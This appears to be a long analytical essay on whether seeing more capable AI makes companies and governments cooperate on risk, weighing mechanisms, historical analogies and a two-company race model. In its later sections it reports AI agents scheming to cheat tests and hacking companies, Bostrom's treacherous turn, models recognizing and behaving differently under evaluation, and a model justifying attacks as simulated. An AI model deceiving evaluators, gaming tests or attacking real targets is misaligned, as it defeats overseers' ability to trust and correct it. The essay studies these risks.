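# Does experience with increasingly capable AI systems make developers and policymakers more cooperative about risk?

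## What is the claim, and what would count as cooperation?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and now runs a smaller firm, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he predicted that people would change their behavior as artificial intelligence became more powerful, with fiercely competing companies starting to work together on safety and governments wanting to act. Other observers expect nearly the opposite. They think companies will mainly see how much they stand to win from more capable systems, and that people stop noticing a danger they live with every day. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who puts off difficult agreements until AI is more powerful is betting that the parties will be more willing then.

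Sutskever's argument, as he put it to Patel, starts from the premise that the whole problem of AI is its power, and that people find it very hard to imagine a power that does not yet exist. He compared this to talking about being old and frail, which people can try to imagine before they return to a present in which none of it is true. He thinks most people who work on AI have the same difficulty, because they judge future systems by the ones they use every day. The systems of 2025 made foolish mistakes that kept them from feeling powerful, however well they scored on tests. Sutskever described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologizes, and then brings the first one back.

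If argument cannot get the point across, a demonstration might. He thought reading an essay about what AI will do could not compare with watching an AI do it. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had meant to go straight for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, without selling products along the way, which would keep it out of what he called the rat race. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI early and in increments, so that people could see it, though he would say only that this "may" affect what the company does. This report calls what he had in mind "exposure", meaning seeing or using a system that can do something earlier systems could not, as distinct from reading arguments about future systems.

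### What Sutskever predicted

The interview contains four separate predictions, and some of them could fail while others come true.

Sutskever predicted that rival companies would collaborate on safety. He saw that year's joint safety test by OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic as a small beginning.

Governments and the public will want to do something as AI becomes more visibly powerful. He did not say what they would do.

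He expects AI companies to become "much more paranoid" about safety when their systems start to feel powerful to the people building them, which he thought had not happened yet.

Sutskever thinks the companies' strategies for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, will converge. He thinks everyone will come to see that the companies must find some way to talk to each other, and that the first real superintelligence should care about people or sentient life, be democratic, or some combination of these.

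None of this is a forecast that anyone will hold back. Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever said it would be nice if extremely powerful systems could be restrained, or if there were "some kind of agreement or something", but he was expressing a wish.

He also hedged these statements, calling them predictions, adding that we will see if he is right, and admitting that he could not say which changes each gain in capability would bring. A more serious problem is that he gave no date or measure for when AI begins to feel powerful. He estimated that the kind of system he had in mind, one that learns as well as a person, was 5 to 20 years away. If rivals fail to cooperate in 2026, a defender of the claim can always reply that the systems are not powerful enough yet. For now, the only testable version of the claim is a graded one, in which behavior shifts somewhat with each advance.

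Sutskever had made the graded form of the claim two years earlier. In his October 2023 TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, he said that "each generation of capability advancements" would change how people see AI and how they behave collectively. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected companies to collaborate to an unprecedented degree out of self-interest, and to share technical information that would make their systems safe. His evidence was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading companies had just set up, and a promise on OpenAI's website to join and help another company, rather than compete with it, if that company were far ahead and very close to AGI.

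This is probably the talk that he told Patel had taken place about three years earlier. The idea is a little older. According to the transcript in *Ilya Sutskever's thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he had already said that the future power of AI would be difficult to imagine, and that with a technology so powerful "it becomes obvious that you need to do something". So he did not come up with the claim to fit the events of 2025 and 2026.

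### Why rivals would not cooperate anyway

The predictions concern frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which train the most capable general models. These companies are racing, meaning that each develops AI faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. People inside the companies describe it similarly. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of these companies, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

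The race is toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors and people do less and less of the work. Some people see this as a prize and others as a danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. A company that believed him would have a reason to slow down, but also a reason to get there before anyone else. Pacing, his proposed remedy, means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models without stopping development.

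### Four steps of cooperation

Cooperation here means action that lowers a shared risk. This includes both joint press releases and arms-control treaties, so it is useful to grade cooperation by what a party gives up.

Signing a statement is the least demanding form of cooperation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Sutskever, who signed, wrote that dealing with the power of future AI would require unprecedented measures and warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Signing may have taken some courage for a junior employee, but no signer committed to slowing anything down.

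A company that shares information gives up some of its secrecy. In their joint test, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other look for faults in its models. Embedded evaluators would go further. They are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's; an Associated Press story, which The Times of Israel ran as *The problem with slowing down AI* (2026), mentioned offices, access badges and company laptops. They let outsiders check a company's claim that it has slowed down, though they do not slow it down by themselves.

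Costly restraint means giving up speed, revenue or a lead over rivals. OpenAI has said it slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns, as Business Today reported in *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*. Such restraint is hard to verify because it requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done. A firm short of computing power, for example, might have paused the same training anyway.

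An enforceable agreement is a contract, law or treaty that parties are not free to abandon if they change their minds, because somebody can penalize them for breaking it. American states have passed frontier AI safety laws, which qualify because a company cannot withdraw from them when a competitor catches up.

On this grading, an agreement that is not legally enforceable counts only as a statement until its signers carry it out. One example is the one-page White House accord on what President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", which six technology executives, including the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, signed in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.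 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The grading measures how much an actor gives up, not how much safer the result is. A binding law may require little more than publishing a document, while one company's voluntary pause could remove a serious risk for a year.

### From exposure to conduct

For exposure to produce lasting cooperation in the way Sutskever describes, it has to change what people believe, their new beliefs have to change the positions they state, those positions have to change what they do, and the new conduct has to persist under competition. Even if each of these four steps had an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

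Many people report that exposure to AI systems changed their beliefs. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. But people who sign a statement of concern are self-selected, and colleagues who saw the same systems without becoming concerned left no comment. Better evidence would come from asking the same people before and after exposure, or from comparing people who differ in exposure and little else. Exposure may also make people less concerned. When Patel remarked on how normal the AI boom felt, Sutskever answered that "we get used to things pretty fast". He thought this was partly because news about AI investment was abstract, and he expected people to feel the effects of AI itself very strongly.

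People can be more or less worried about AI risk than they say. An executive may hide worry to avoid alarming investors, or exaggerate it to make the product seem impressive. Statements are therefore weak evidence of belief, especially when the speaker has something to sell.

Positions, in turn, need not govern conduct. Many frontier companies have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A threshold is a stated position, and its worth becomes clear only when a model reaches it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, but said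 that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its choices in ways that are not obvious. If he is right, even a real sacrifice is weaker evidence of a company's motives than it seems.

Many people expect the claim to fail because of competition. Scientists set a precedent for restraint in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to keep research on new DNA technologies from outpacing their understanding of the risks. But Homeland Security News Wire pointed out in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* that while scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, commercial rivals rarely do. If a company slows down for a month while its competitors do the same, that is some evidence of cooperation, but it would be much stronger evidence if the company stayed slow after a competitor pulled ahead.

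Cooperation can also occur without the earlier links in the chain. A company whose managers dismiss the danger will still submit to an audit if the law requires one. Cooperation alone therefore does not establish that exposure caused it.

### Telling causes apart

The order of events also doesn't establish whether experience with more capable systems made people more cooperative. New models come out every few months, so almost anything that happens in AI policy happens shortly after a gain in capability. Several other causes were at work in the same years.

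Elections bring in new officials, whose views on regulation may differ from their predecessors' for reasons unrelated to what the latest model can do. Lobbying can produce rules that seem cautious but protect the leading company, which may welcome requirements its followers would struggle to meet. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times made this type of accusation against Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

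A planned share sale can push what a company says and what it does about risk in opposite directions. The company has reason to sound responsible and to tell investors that its technology is powerful enough to be frightening, but it has equally good reason not to fall behind. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for very large public offerings in 2026, though OpenAI then postponed its own. Alberto found interpretations of Amodei's essay ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a sincere proposal that did not go nearly far enough.

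Incidents are the hardest to classify. A warning shot is an incident that shows a danger clearly without causing a catastrophe, and politicians cite such incidents as their reason for acting. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) applied the phrase to reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. An incident like this is partly a form of exposure, since weaker agents could not have done it, but it may also reflect ordinary carelessness about security. If people act only after something has gone wrong, cooperation depends on accidents that are serious enough to prompt action, but not catastrophic, happening in time. That is a much less reassuring theory than Sutskever's. When Amodei joined the calls for slower progress that September, he cited both the acceleration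 of AI research and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. His essay does not show how much each influenced him.

Dates can sometimes rule out a cause. In Axios's chronology, Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden security flaws, and in June it called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. OpenAI disclosed the attack by its agents only in late July, so the attack cannot explain Anthropic's call. The approaching share sale could still explain it, and so could Anthropic's disclosure, made with the call, that Claude was now writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. To separate those explanations, it would help to know how people with no shares to sell responded to the same systems.

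## How could seeing more capable AI change what people do?

Someone who watches an AI system do something new may become more careful, race harder, or get used to it within a month. Writers on AI have given reasons to expect each of these reactions, most of them years before the events of 2026. The same person can also have more than one reaction. An executive who sees a model break into a computer network can recognize both a danger and a potential product, and can be used to the capability by the next release.

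### Gradual release

OpenAI had adopted the hopeful case as company policy well before Sutskever's interview with Patel. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), published about three months after ChatGPT's release, described a plan to deploy successively more powerful systems and learn from running them in the real world. In it, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and downsides personally, adapt the economy and put regulation in place.

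OpenAI itself also expected to learn. It reasoned that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult. It therefore proposed a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", a phrase The Decoder's *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training* quoted at the time.

Under this plan, each release is meant to prepare society for the next. That works only if institutions adapt about as fast as the models improve, and Altman himself expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster.

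In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that doesn't regret pumping oil and has no plans to stop, but promises to handle climate change very well later. He suggested that even if such a company were sincere, its business might incline it to wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes.

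Gradual release also doesn't inform people about models a company hasn't released. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate referred to an internal model newer than the one Anthropic put on sale that month. The two models were reasonably close in ability.

Some systems may be too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos only to selected organizations, so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a company had initially withheld entirely from public use. If that becomes normal, most people will only hear about the most striking systems secondhand, which is more like reading Sutskever's essay than seeing for themselves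 what an AI can do.

### A vague danger becomes concrete

Sutskever's own explanation is that people cannot feel a danger they have to imagine. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* illustrates this with a blood test. Its author knew that a habit was unhealthy but was young, felt fine and carried on, until a routine test at work showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Seeing the number made the future feel real, and the author changed the habit almost immediately.

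However, a patient who changes a habit gets the whole benefit, while a company that holds back a model bears the loss alone and shares the benefit with everyone, including competitors that did not hold back. The patient could also use a laboratory's reference range to tell which numbers were too high, and AI developers have no standard that is as widely accepted.

Another difficulty is that a demonstration may persuade only people who have already thought about what it would imply. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how its author saw a computer talk and knew at once, "in my gut", that AI beyond the human level would arrive within the author's lifetime. But the author had already spent years working out what this would mean, how long regulation would take and who else was worried, and compares this preparation to a row of dominoes waiting for a push.

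If that experience is typical, Sutskever draws too sharp a contrast between reading an essay and watching an AI, because people may need the essay to understand what the demonstration means. Someone who hasn't read such essays would see an entertaining new product. People who enjoy the product may go on to read the essays, so seeing AI could still change their minds, but more slowly than if the first sight of it were enough.

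### Evidence replaces argument

Once people have seen an AI system do something, they no longer need to argue about whether AI will ever be able to do it and can argue about what to do next.

A test result can prompt more specific advice than an essay probably would. One example came on December 1, 2026, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network intended as its hardest hacking test, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a typical run costing $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organizations to treat any analysis of cyber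 risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

The test conditions left the result open to dispute. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

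Evidence like this is useful to cautious people partly because it does not depend on their judgment, so listeners can't dismiss it as nervousness. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, observed that it is better to be able to ask whether someone has seen GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, than to say that AI seems scary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives a reason to expect less from such evidence. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that AI accomplishes will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Yudkowsky did take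 AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, as a sign that fairly general methods went further than expected. But he argued that anyone who prefers to can always claim in public that a milestone only shows the task was easy.

This objection matters much less when the ability is harmful in itself. A bank has to repair its network even if hacking turns out to be easy for a computer. Evidence should therefore influence people most on specific dangers with specific remedies, and least on whether companies could lose control of some future system.

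### Learning that others have seen it too

People may believe that AI is dangerous but say nothing because they do not want to look foolish. Yudkowsky thought this explained much of the inaction he saw in 2017, and he illustrated it with a 1968 experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

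They also tested groups of three students with no actors. If the students had behaved as they did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98), but someone did in only three of the eight. Only one of the 24 students reported the smoke in the first four minutes, according to the original paper as quoted in a reader's comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace's reply to Yudkowsky.

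Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm changes this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He thought an alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but that people leave when it sounds because leaving is no longer embarrassing.

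If AI worked like this, one striking enough system would let worried engineers and officials speak up together. Yudkowsky predicted that no system would do this before AGI itself, partly because even inventors cannot tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. AI researchers also won't find their work getting easier as AGI approaches, because they are paid well only to work on what is still hard.

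Yudkowsky asked a conference panel of well-known researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future had not come from any model of progress.

Some of what he expected has happened. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have since managed them all, but this did not lead to general agreement that AGI was close.

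Grace accepted that people hide their fear, which she called "fear shame", but she doubted that they were waiting for an alarm or needed one. Real fire alarms do not reliably empty buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing as well. She suspected that alarms help mainly by waking people who had not noticed a fire and by making clear that an authority expects everyone to leave.

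She argues that people have also responded to other dangers without an alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with small groups who investigated it, and spread after the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976. The scientists who organized the Asilomar meeting on DNA research faced opposition from colleagues to the end. If she is right, fear of embarrassment slows the response to AI but doesn't stop it, and each new system makes caution slightly easier to defend.

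One of Grace's readers objected that the rarity of alarms was not reassuring, citing COVID-19 and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence that people don't respond adequately without them. Grace's examples do suffer from selection bias, because it is easy to list dangers that people recognized in time as successes of gradual concern.

The social penalty that both writers describe was real. In April 2022, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, to sound the alarm about how soon AGI might come. Its author soon retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived" and apologized to everyone. Four years later, employees across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier* without similar stigma. That looks more like the slow accumulation Grace describes than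 like an alarm. Even so, a public list of names serves part of the same purpose as an alarm, because each reader learns who else is worried and knows that colleagues have read the same list.

Grace notes that Latané and Darley leaned toward another explanation of the smoke experiment, which is that people who see others staying calm conclude that the smoke is harmless. If AI engineers are privately worried and hide it, one public event could lead them to voice a great deal of concern. But if their colleagues' calm has persuaded them that there is nothing to worry about, they will have no concerns to raise even when it is safe to speak.

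Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. Someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency does not look frightened, and neither do the people who later follow it. A company's capability thresholds are alarms of this sort, and people can act on them without having to agree at the time about how worrying a model is.

### A warning shot opens a moment for new policy

After an incident, officials want to act, and they may consider a ready proposal that they would not have considered a month earlier. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that an effective incident has to come early enough for people to respond, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and differ from what observers expected. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that it should show both impressive ability and clear misalignment. Otherwise people can blame a bug if the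 AI seems clumsy, or the criminal who gave it orders if it seems capable.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares was unconvinced that even a good warning shot would help much. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalled telling people in early 2021 that, after COVID had killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, it was time to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or dangerous. If that failed, he argued, coordination on AI would fail too. By his account, almost nothing had come of the effort by October 2022. He thought the virus research had hardly any economic interests behind it, only "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool", whereas AI has enormous ones and the argument for expecting a catastrophe from it is more abstract.

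This view rests on what Yudkowsky called the law of continued failure. He argued that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of them, because a country able to respond well would not have used such passwords.

Soares's readers offered counterexamples. One cited the response to the September 11 attacks, the work on the Y2K computer bug, and the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Programmers did most of the Y2K work before anything had gone wrong. A reply to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* on another forum suggested the bans on biological weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A reader in Britain had the impression from the pandemic that influencing policy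 was easy. A defender of Soares countered that AI was a harder problem than any that governments had solved, so doing as well as they had on Y2K would not be enough.

Both sides were arguing from very few cases. COVID is one event, and the lack of a ban on one type of research is weak evidence about whether governments can act at all. Soares made a stronger point when he said that people who expect governments to become reasonable after a warning shot need to explain why. He took seriously one possible explanation, that the people advising caution were young and would have more senior jobs by the next shock.

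People also have to understand what happened in an incident. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says that society has already "flubbed" several AI warning shots because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Since a warning shot stops short of catastrophe, skeptics can always say that the problem was minor and is now fixed. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is working on what to do after an ambiguous one. If proposals are not ready, the chance to change policy may pass while people are still arguing about what they saw.

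### Why the same experience could intensify the race

People who see what a powerful AI system can do may also want to use it, including for harm. The Zero Energy result showed defenders that their risk assessments were out of date, but would-be attackers could also learn from it that a skilled attack might cost $168.

Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by one of Soares's readers, argued that this makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Building larger bombs did not bring in more money. An AI company may earn more from each more capable model until one causes a disaster, and the company can't tell in advance which one will. Each demonstration makes the earnings easier to picture, while people still have to imagine the disaster, so Sutskever's own observation counts against him.

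People who see how much they could gain from more capable AI may also see that they could lose everything by trying to seize it. Researchers use mathematical models of an AI race to study how these considerations balance. People do not always take the power available to them. Zvi wrote that Anthropic could in theory have used the security flaws that Claude Mythos found but refused this power, though he added that "this does not happen often".

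A demonstration also shows competitors that a feat is possible. Yudkowsky noted that most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. From then on, any government considering a bomb program knew that a bomb would work. In AI, competitors also tend to learn the method soon after. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old the field's neural network results would have to be for a single graduate student to reproduce any of them in a week, and the most common answer was five years.

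Companies can try to keep their methods secret. The Decoder reported in 2023 that OpenAI would publish little about its models, which scientists criticized. But a company that sells access to a model cannot hide what the model does. Seeing a new capability should mostly affect the companies behind the leader, since the leader already knew it was possible.

The remaining reason to race is fear of a rival. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, as an example of a shock that changed institutions. Sputnik hurt nobody, but Americans were alarmed that only the Soviets had a satellite. The United States responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science and rockets.

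Fear between rivals can also lead to agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the two larger powers close to nuclear war. Sputnik made Americans afraid of falling behind, whereas the crisis made both governments afraid of the weapons themselves. An AI demonstration could cause either fear, depending on whether the people watching think mainly about what the system might do or about who owns it.

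### Getting used to it

A new model arrives every few months, and people judge it against the last one. Zvi's review of Claude Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 model, is an example. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for the previous model. Despite this near doubling, Zvi described the results as a modest improvement all around and wrote that "the frog continues to boil". He expected a model to cross an important line at some point, and he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance.

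Altman wanted AI to be released gradually, in small steps, so that people could adapt. But according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, small steps are also why people fail to notice that anything has changed. People might adapt by writing a law, or by no longer feeling that one is needed.

Daily use may reinforce the effect because people keep seeing AI systems fail. Yudkowsky described researchers who believed AGI was far away because they spent so much time with AI systems and saw all the ways the systems were still stupid. The model Sutskever described, which keeps bringing back the same bug, would not frighten the programmer using it.

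People sometimes worry less about AI because they have learned something. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it did not know what a system that wrote text on demand would do to the world. Zvi considers that caution highly reasonable for the time, although it "sounds funny now", since GPT-2 was harmless. People who stopped worrying about GPT-2 were correcting a mistake, but they learned only about GPT-2, not about the models that came after it. People who feel calmer because they learned something, and not merely because they got used to AI, should be able to say which feared harm did not occur and why.

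### Reassurance from good behavior

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more dangerous mistake, which is to infer that smarter AI is safer AI. He imagined a period in which people naturally infer this because AI systems, such as driverless cars, cause fewer accidents as they become more capable. Eventually a team builds a far more capable system, watches it behave well in a closed environment and releases it. By then large industries depend on AI, and anyone urging caution belongs to a group whose warnings have been wrong many times.

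An AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it no longer has that reason and may stop cooperating, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. In that case, its earlier good behavior was not evidence of how it would behave later.

AI systems might be bad at deception before they are good at it, so people would catch some early attempts. That would be reassuring only if developers then removed the underlying problem, but they might instead train a model until it stopped getting caught. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research identified the risk that training against scheming could teach a model to scheme "more carefully and covertly", as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*.

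Bostrom's scenario requires an AI that can tell when people are checking on it, and that condition now largely holds. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a new model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave better because of it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would "generally behave unusually well" after recognizing a test. But a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

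Success seemed to depend on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. In attempts where it correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Where it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which gave it reason to distrust the warning, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This is not evidence of a treacherous turn, because an AI trying to win its makers' trust would not have done worse under observation. It does support Bostrom's more modest point that behavior in a test can be a poor guide to behavior elsewhere, since this test made the models look less safe than they were.

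Nobody has a good estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes models' behavior in general. On LessWrong, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) noted that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed strong signs that this awareness had influced a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. AISI and Anthropic have also disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

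Bad behavior in a test is still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that often justified attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advised evaluators not to excuse misconduct on the grounds that the model believed it was in a simulation.

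Specialists have little excuse for taking false comfort from test results. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that awareness of being tested could weaken such results as evidence of alignment, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Most users do not read risk reports. They judge an AI by whether it has failed them recently, and the better it behaves, the more they entrust to it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts Anthropic's comparison of this to mountaineering, where a skilled and careful guide can put climbers in more danger because clients hire such guides for harder climbs. Good behavior can therefore increase the total risk even if it is sincere.

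### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could explain the same event. A government that funds an AI testing institute after a foreign breakthrough may fear the technology, the country that made it, or both. Asking who responds, how soon, and whether the response lasts is often more revealing.

| Mechanism | What we should observe if it is strong | What would count against it |
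|---|---|---|
| A danger becomes concrete | People who use the newest systems worry more than similar people who have only read about them | Heavy users are no more worried, or less |
| Evidence replaces argument | Official advice changes soon after a test result and concerns the ability tested | Officials keep their positions whatever the tests find |
| People learn that others have seen it too | Many people speak up within a few weeks, including some who had kept quiet for years | The same few people speak up each time |
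| A warning shot opens a moment for policy | New rules follow incidents more closely than they follow releases, and stalled proposals suddenly pass | Rules arrive at the same rate with or without incidents |
| The system shows the size of the prize | Companies invest more in an ability after a demonstration, even while calling it dangerous | Companies give up income from the ability |
| The system shows that a feat is possible | Followers match a feat faster than the leader achieved it | Followers need as long as the leader did |
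| Fear of a rival | Governments spend more after a foreign advance and relax safety rules | Governments respond to the advance by proposing talks |
| Habituation | Similar gains in ability cause less concern each time | Concern holds steady or builds up |
| False reassurance | Companies give well-behaved models more access and less supervision | Supervision stays in place until there is better evidence than good behavior |

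The gradual growth in concern that Grace predicts is particularly easy to confuse with habituation, because both imply a muted reaction to any single release. Over several years, concern should grow if Grace is right and fade if people are getting used to AI, so the useful evidence comes from asking people the same questions repeatedly as the systems improve.

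## What do mathematical models of an AI race predict?

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. In its models, rivals who each look after their own interests sometimes keep racing even after they are convinced that AI is dangerous. The models can't show whether seeing a powerful AI system convinces anyone of that danger.

### A race between two companies

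In an invented example, two companies each decide whether to race or to pace, without knowing what the other will choose. Building the most advanced AI is worth V, and the companies share this prize equally unless one of them races alone and takes it all. If either company races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that wipes out the prize and costs each company C.

If both companies pace, each gets V/2. If only one company races, it expects V(1 − p) − Cp and its rival expects −Cp. If both race, each expects (V/2)(1 − p) − Cp. The table shows the results when V is 10 and C is 20.

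| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both pace | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 each | 7 for the racer, −2 for the other | 2.5 each |
| 30% | 5 each | 1 for the racer, −6 for the other | −2.5 each |

When p is 10%, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2.5 each, although they would get 5 each if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When p is 30%, a company that expects its rival to pace should pace too, because it gets 5 by pacing and only 1 by racing. In general, racing against a company that paces is worthwhile only if V(1 − p) − Cp exceeds V/2, so p must be below V/(2(V + C)). Here that threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

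Above the threshold, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone. A company that paces while its rival races faces the same risk of catastrophe as if it also raced, but loses its share of the prize, so its expected payoff is −6 instead of −2.5. Each company therefore has to trust that the other sees the danger and will act on it.

The more dangerous racing is, the less a company needs to trust its rival before pacing. If racing carries a 20% risk, a company should pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to pace. That threshold falls to 47% at a 30% risk and 20% at a 50% risk. The game partly supports Sutskever, since rivals who become more frightened need less trust in each other to cooperate.

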